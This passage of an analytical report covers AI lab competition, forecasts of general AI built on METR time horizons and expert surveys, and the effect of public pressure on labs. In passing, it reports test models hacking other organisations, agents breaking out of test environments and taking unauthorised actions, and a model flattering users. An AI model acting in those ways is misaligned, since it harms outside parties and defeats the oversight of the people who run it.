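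Commercial pressure can also exist without competition. A lab with no rivals would still earn money sooner by releasing sooner, and its managers might still prefer new products to safety research. Leike's complaint about shiny products could also apply to a monopoly. Blaming competition in particular would require showing that the lab took more care when its rivals were further behind.

Two events can also share a cause. When a new generation of chips arrives, several labs may finish bigger models in the same month and rush to release them, so that each lab appears to be reacting to the others. Growing capability could likewise explain why labs rewrote their safety policies at about the same time, since promises they made about weak models become harder to keep once the models are strong.

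The condition about a significant lead ties Anthropic's policy directly to the position of its rivals. A policy's wording can be better evidence than its timing, which in this case could suggest government pressure because Axios reported the revision during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. OpenAI's clause is also tied to competition, since its trigger is another developer's release. These are the strongest signs in the public record that competition weakens safety commitments, though a clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't prove that a lab has used it.

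Surprises are better evidence of competition's effects than scheduled events are. OpenAI can't have planned for DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and Altman said afterward that the company would bring some releases forward. The public doesn't know whether it also shortened its tests.

Evaluators embedded in a lab could check whether competition leads it to cut testing. They could record the planned release date and testing schedule for each model, then compare these plans with what the lab did after a rival's unexpected release. Competition would be the likely cause if the lab dropped tests only after such releases. If tests became shorter at the same rate in months without one, better automation or a general loss of caution would be a more plausible explanation.

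## When researchers expect general AI

Evaluators would have to follow several releases to tell whether rivalry shortens safety tests, and legislatures usually work even more slowly. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to go from proposal to law. If general AI is a year away, a similar law would come too late to govern how companies build it, but if it is 20 years away, governments have time to watch the technology and correct their mistakes.

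The date also affects how much a delay would help. If general AI would otherwise arrive in a year, a six-month delay gives safety researchers 50% more time, but if it would arrive in 20 years, the same delay gives them only 2.5% more. People who expect general AI soon therefore have a stronger reason to want a slowdown now, while those who expect it in the 2040s can reasonably ask for better evidence first.

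### How the definition moves the date

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers answered two different questions about when machines would match people. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the wording of the question moved the answer by almost 70 years.

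Forecasters now often use narrower milestones, which are easier to argue about:

| Milestone | Who uses it | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Write software so well that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Do AI research so well that a lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers working without it |
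| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Outperform the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI | OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| General AI | Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Pass a long conversational test and several exams, and assemble a model car from its instructions |

An AI system could outperform every expert who works at a desk and still fail to assemble the model car that Metaculus' definition requires. Someone who expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 may therefore agree with someone who expects AI that meets that definition in 2035.

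Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also distinguishes the date when AI gains an ability from the date when it changes the physical world, and from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Lawmakers need to act before that point, which could come before general AI or years after it, depending on how general AI is defined.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

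METR measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It gives people and models the same tasks, records how long the people take, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

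To extrapolate, count the doublings needed to reach a longer task and multiply them by the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
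| 3.6 months | 9.5 months, or September 2027 | 22 months, or autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | 18 months, or mid-2028 | 43 months, or mid-2030 |

The doubling time affects these dates more than the starting point does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so it would move every date in the top row by about four months. Using the slower doubling time delays the date for a work-year horizon by 21 months.

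ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the result still depends on which years and tasks METR includes. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, and in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her forecast. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months. This is a reason to take the slower row of the table seriously, although it isn't a fair measure of the trend, because METR changed the tasks in between and the February estimate could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

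Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's January estimates, leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth measured since 2023 came where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

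Fithian found that for tasks longer than half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length, which gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown. But there is little evidence about very long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

### Why a long time horizon is not general AI

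A model that can complete a 2,000-hour software task can't necessarily do a year of somebody's job. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. An employee also has to decide which problems are worth solving, learn from colleagues and notice when the instructions are wrong.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

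The 50% success rate is another limitation, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates from the trends that the best model in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's figure for its own research work was about 12 minutes, and Google's was about nine.

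That comparison is between the best model anywhere and the ones OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks from more than 130-fold to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. A 33-fold gap is still five doublings, so if horizons in real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam finds that they are growing more slowly than that.

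Critics object that some real tasks may be impossible, which makes 80% reliability a harsh test. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap between real work and the benchmark is smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Real work seems harder for AI than the benchmark, but by much less than the most dramatic comparison suggests.

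### The AI Futures Project's scenario and models

Scenario models try to predict what happens when AI starts to speed up its own development. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), began as a month-by-month story of how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because they thought the process could take much longer than in the story and could not go much faster.

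In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, events that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% figure to 75%. However, the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

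AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts considerably. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast again. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their individual forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

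They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
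| Run the group's full model, keeping only the versions that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's report about it. If METR overestimated the speed-up, that one error would make several of the dates too early.

There is some reason to think this estimate is too high. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. When a measurement is that surprising, the model or the measurement may be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

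Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date when AI can automate AI research from what happens afterwards. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must lead to more discoveries, and those discoveries must produce still better AI. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first link but weaker evidence for the second, because research may slow later when labs don't have enough chips to test all of AI's ideas. On this view, a lab could automate its researchers' work in 2027 and still take years to build general AI.

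Others who study the same evidence disagree about how fast AI will progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

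### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys capture a wider range of opinion than a small group of forecasters. Their results changed little between 2016 and 2022. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2058, and a new group surveyed in 2019 said 2060. However, people who answered both times moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076, just as large language models were beginning to improve. AI Impacts' 2022 survey also gave 2060. Its 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, gave 2047, 13 years earlier.

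A more recent forecast has already failed. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems.

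Researchers may be more accurate about work such as nursing or management than they were about mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can often check a proof. So this miss doesn't show that every survey date is 28 years too late. But a forecast of 2047 for every task required a view on how quickly AI would master the hardest mathematics, and most of the researchers were wrong about that, even though they publish research on AI.

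### Forecasting platforms and panels

Metaculus combines predictions from many users and scores them once the answers are known. At the end of 2024, its users gave a 50% chance of general AI by about 2031, under a definition that includes assembling a model car. That forecast predates most of the progress described here, so it is mainly useful for showing how much forecasters and AI researchers disagreed at the time.

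The LEAP panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) about measurable steps toward general AI. Most of the panel expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

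Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, was more optimistic about AI than most but still underestimated its progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts did somewhat better.

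Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Having underestimated what AI can do is therefore not by itself a reason to bring forward forecasts of its economic effects by the same amount. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption would explain why AI's abilities have grown faster than forecast but its economic effects haven't.

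### What lab leaders predict

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years. They have an obvious commercial interest in such forecasts, since investors will pay more for a company that seems close to a huge payoff. They also know about models that nobody outside their companies can test.

Company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than their incentives would suggest. Todd found that they were mostly the only group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in 6 to 18 months. For example, Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the company's new code.

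Predictions about general AI, unlike those about code, often can't be checked, because a leader can choose the definition afterwards. OpenAI's leaders were already referring to its arrival in September 2026, while METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI designed. The record supports taking leaders' forecasts of specific abilities seriously, and asking exactly what they mean by general AI when they give a date for it.

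### The case for later dates

In 2026, many people who argue for later dates mean a few years later rather than several decades. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues in more detail against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Tadepalli's best argument is that automating AI research doesn't necessarily produce general AI. A superhuman researcher might quickly find better training methods but still lack data on how to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. It would have to collect that data from the outside world, where results arrive slowly and success is hard to define. METR studied research at one AI lab, so its report provides little evidence of how long this would take. Mowshowitz expects the step from automated research to general AI to be quick, because a lab could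 assign its new AI researchers to whatever the system still did badly. Nobody has built such a researcher, so there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

Tadepalli also doubts the reports of how much AI helps at Anthropic, where staff said in informal polls that it was making their work up to 12 times as fast. He considers a speedup of seven times, a figure he had used in an earlier analysis. If a team must be four times as large to work twice as fast, making every researcher seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times the staff. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models, which Tadepalli doubts.

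OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, the latest models make each person only about 1.3 times as fast. This is a more careful way to ask than a poll, but it measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the full benefit of AI must be larger. Anthropic's benefit may also differ from OpenAI's.

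Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a leading lab because he thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models have since done very well on benchmarks, although their results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If a lab can catch up without Anthropic's apparent speed-up, AI may not yet be the main factor in who leads. However, the comparison covers only public models, and Tadepalli accepts that a gap probably remains between the labs' internal models.

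These arguments are stronger against general AI in 2027 than against automated AI research in 2027 or 2028. They also give little support to the survey date of 2047. Someone who accepted all of them could still expect general AI around 2030.

### How rivalry changes the dates

Every extrapolation assumes something about competition between labs, even if the forecaster never mentions it. Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete, grew while labs were multiplying their spending on chips. Extending the trend assumes that investors will keep funding this growth. If they lost interest, time horizons would probably grow more slowly. Competition also affects how long a lab would test an automated researcher before putting it to work.

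Forecasts can affect the race in turn. A lab that believes its rival will automate research in 2027 has a reason to hurry, while a government that believes the same has a reason to step in. The forecast might then help bring about the event it predicts, or help prevent it.

Most published dates for general AI leave out the possibility of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much, and AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Mowshowitz writes that pacing or a pause would lengthen timelines, but doesn't say by how much.

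Gan calculates that takeoff would last 18 months if three labs race and 69 months under a common rule, though these figures are not a forecast. If takeoff began with an Automated Coder in mid-2027, it would end with Top-Expert-Dominating AI around the end of 2028 in a race, or in the spring of 2033 under the rule.

A rougher comparison uses METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and would reach a work-year in about 22 months. If the labs agreed to work at half speed and the doubling time rose to 7.2 months, reaching a work-year would take about 45 months. That is a delay of almost two years, about as much as Amodei hopes for. A one-off pause of six months would delay it by only six months.

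Whether anyone will agree to a slowdown is harder to forecast than what AI will be able to do. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but most of his predictions about politics and culture failed (Nardo, 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*). One sign that the political conditions may be changing is a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

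## Whether public pressure changes what companies do

Even when most AI researchers favour slower development, opinion can slow a lab only if people the lab depends on act on it. Customers can switch to a rival, and staff can resign or refuse to work on a project. Investors can withhold capital, towns can refuse permission for data centres, and voters can elect people who will pass laws. These groups want different things, so pressure that makes a company change a contract may not affect how fast it trains its next model.

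### Customers and employees

Labs can respond to customers within days, but customer pressure doesn't always favour caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so much that the company quickly restored the model for subscribers. OpenAI had earlier had to correct the same model for flattering people.

Customers and staff put pressure on AI companies in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described a joint appeal for limits on military AI. The signatories thought officials were pressing each company with the fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI made a deal with the department anyway, and some of its users left for Claude. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic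 and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The timing suggests that the protest led to the new wording, but it doesn't show whether staff or customers mattered more.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract expire and promising not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

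In both disputes, employees opposed a particular contract, which a large company could change or give up at little cost. Older models lose revenue quickly on OpenRouter, which suggests that slowing development would cost a lab far more.

### Campaigns for a slower pace

| Campaign | Demand | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio |
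| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | That Anthropic stop its work, and that Google DeepMind promise to stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did | A few protesters outside the two companies' offices |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 100,000 signatories, including Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
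| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch, and 1,386 by September |

No leading lab announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a concession. Musk started a rival lab, xAI, within months of signing. Governments did more than the labs. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed officials.

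The 2025 statement had no visible effect on the labs' development plans either. Representative Greg Casar later co-sponsored a bill with a similar aim, but a more immediate explanation for his concern is that test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations. In August 2026, his office sent a letter asking for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies because of these hacks (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

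In January 2026, Hassabis said that he would support a pause if every company and country took part, which is close to what the hunger strikers outside his office had wanted. But he had spoken in favour of international cooperation for years, so the strikers may not have changed his mind. Street protests have remained small. In October, an Associated Press photograph published with *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) showed only a small group with signs outside a New York City Council hearing on AI safety.

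*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to classify, because many of its signatories run the companies it concerns. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders among the first to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind also signed. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which Mowshowitz reproduces. This looks more like an industry lobbying its government than staff rebelling against their employers.

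The letter's signatories also direct their request to the government and ask nothing of the companies. They want help building the tools for a slowdown, which labs would use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But a letter can change what rivals believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will slow down only if the other does, a public list of willing people at every major lab could be useful even if the government ignored the letter.

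After the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, attributes this partly to growing concern among staff. The incidents are a simpler explanation, since a company whose model has broken into another firm's systems has its own reasons to investigate. The pause was also short at OpenAI, which began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, a month after the letter.

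### The resignation that reached Congress

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. His post had more than 115 million views within two days, and he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

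Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. Support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped it spread. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. The warning also came weeks after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, so readers had a real example to connect it with. However, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

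The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from lab employees, as Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found. It drew in lawmakers who seldom took a strong position on AI:

- Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.
- Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI.
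- Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI with questions about its rogue agents.
- Democratic Senators Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly called for new rules.

Coxon's post probably led more politicians to speak publicly, but it didn't start the legislation, since much of the underlying work had begun earlier. Thune had spent some time on the bill by July, according to Rozen, and Casar requested hearings four weeks before the resignation. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the rogue-agent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

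The same problem arises in crediting Coxon with the lab leaders' call for pacing on 12 September, five days after he quit. Altman had told reporters in July that he and White House officials had discussed the need to slow down. On 6 September, the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every lab. Berkowitz suggested another motive, that with elections 51 days away, putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

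Companies that act to forestall a stricter law are still responding to public pressure. If that is their motive, they can be expected to do enough to make legislation seem unnecessary, then lose interest once the threat fades. OpenAI appointed outside assessors after the November elections, which counts against the most cynical version of this theory, but it gave them less access than Altman had promised in September.

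### What Americans want, and how much they care

The best recent poll on the speed of AI development comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

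Opinion was similar months before the September news, so fear caused by that news doesn't explain this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in a February survey, even though 16% said they were not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll. At the low end, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast.

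Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that publishes polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. The results appear in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026):

| Choice | Support for the ban | Support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
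| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or require safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

The proposed ban on AI would last only until research proved stronger systems safe. A campaigner could use the same survey to claim that 63% of voters want a ban or that only 21% do. The institute's more sensible interpretation is that many people choose a ban mainly because they dislike having no rules. The survey sampled people who had volunteered for online surveys, so the large difference between answers to the questions is more reliable than any single percentage.

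Other polls suggest that most people want to restrain AI rather than end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, which is a narrower position than opposing AI in general.

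The argument about China seems to persuade the public less than the administration. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a highly important government priority, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, tested the trade-off directly and found that voters still preferred regulation. Working with other countries is more divisive, as a May poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with them on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted America to act independently.

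Public support for a slowdown dates back to at least August 2023, when 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, according to a collection of polls by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). Labs then increased their spending for three years. Most of these voters choose candidates based on other issues, so politicians can safely ignore their preference.

In *Data Center Doldrums*, Alex Lundry (2026), who tracks polls and local votes on data centres, compares measures of how much the issue mattered in the November elections. In one of them, an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for, only 3% named data centres as their most important issue. Another pollster, quoted by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*,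 put AI at 1%, last among the options.

These figures are compatible, because people can call many things a major factor but can choose only one top issue. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the OpenAI-funded survey, a random half of respondents were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but randomly dividing the sample is a sound way to measure the effect of wording.

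### Votes against data centres

Local opposition affects data centres, which every lab needs. By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. Mills cites Ballotpedia, an election reference site, which counted 40 out of 41. Roughly 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, a tiny share of the national electorate, and places that put a data centre on the ballot probably had unusually strong opposition. But in exit polls, about three quarters of voters nationally said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

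Most of this anger isn't about general AI. Asked what worried them about data centres, 23% of respondents to the OpenAI-funded survey chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. A lab could therefore win over some opponents by paying for its own power, without changing how fast it develops AI.

Opposition to data centres has changed what politicians do. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres before the 2026 midterms. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that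 political groups funded by AI's supporters struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Data centres may not have decided those races, since Donald Trump was also unpopular and prices were high. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the backlash hurt Republicans, but concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to advertise on the issue.

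There is better evidence that local opposition stops individual projects than that it slows AI. In Wilmington, Ohio, a developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, before residents voted to overturn the rezoning. Yet capital spending by the four largest technology companies rose 84% in the year to the third quarter. If new computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and local bans blocked a tenth of it each year, the industry would be delayed by only about six weeks. A larger or national moratorium could cause a much longer delay.

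Local bans have an advantage over a boycott of a single company because they raise costs for every lab that needs a new site. But they also favour labs that already have sites or enough money to build abroad.

### Why investors have not stopped the race

Coxon resigned as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. SiliconANGLE reported that the investor Azeem Azhar said the risk of extinction should appear in the company's prospectus if the company was honest. Companies must tell buyers about serious risks to the business, but disclosing a risk doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. Disclosure can even protect the company if investors later complain that they weren't warned.

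Anthropic's share sale still went ahead in November. AI stocks had fallen after the lab leaders called for slower development. Investors therefore seemed more worried about lost growth than about an employee's warning about human survival, as the hazard externality would predict.

### How spray cans changed before the law did

The decline of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans is a well-documented case of consumers changing an industry. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1975, the manufacturer S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The federal ban on most CFC aerosols came in 1978, so it can't have directly caused these earlier changes, although companies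 could see that regulation was likely.

Cheap alternatives made this much easier. People could buy a roll-on deodorant, and manufacturers could use other propellants that often cost less. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy substitute, and their makers kept using CFCs. Worldwide production began to rise again in the 1980s. It took an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to end CFC production. The protocol limited production country by country and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

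People who stopped buying spray cans reduced the use of CFCs, but a customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude only moves money from one frontier lab to another. Consumers could reduce the labs' total revenue by giving up AI altogether, but few who rely on it at work are likely to. This comparison suggests that public pressure can get companies to make easy changes, such as rewording a contract or publishing a missing safety report, but that slowing the whole industry would probably take a rule that applies to every company.

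### Does pressure punish honesty?

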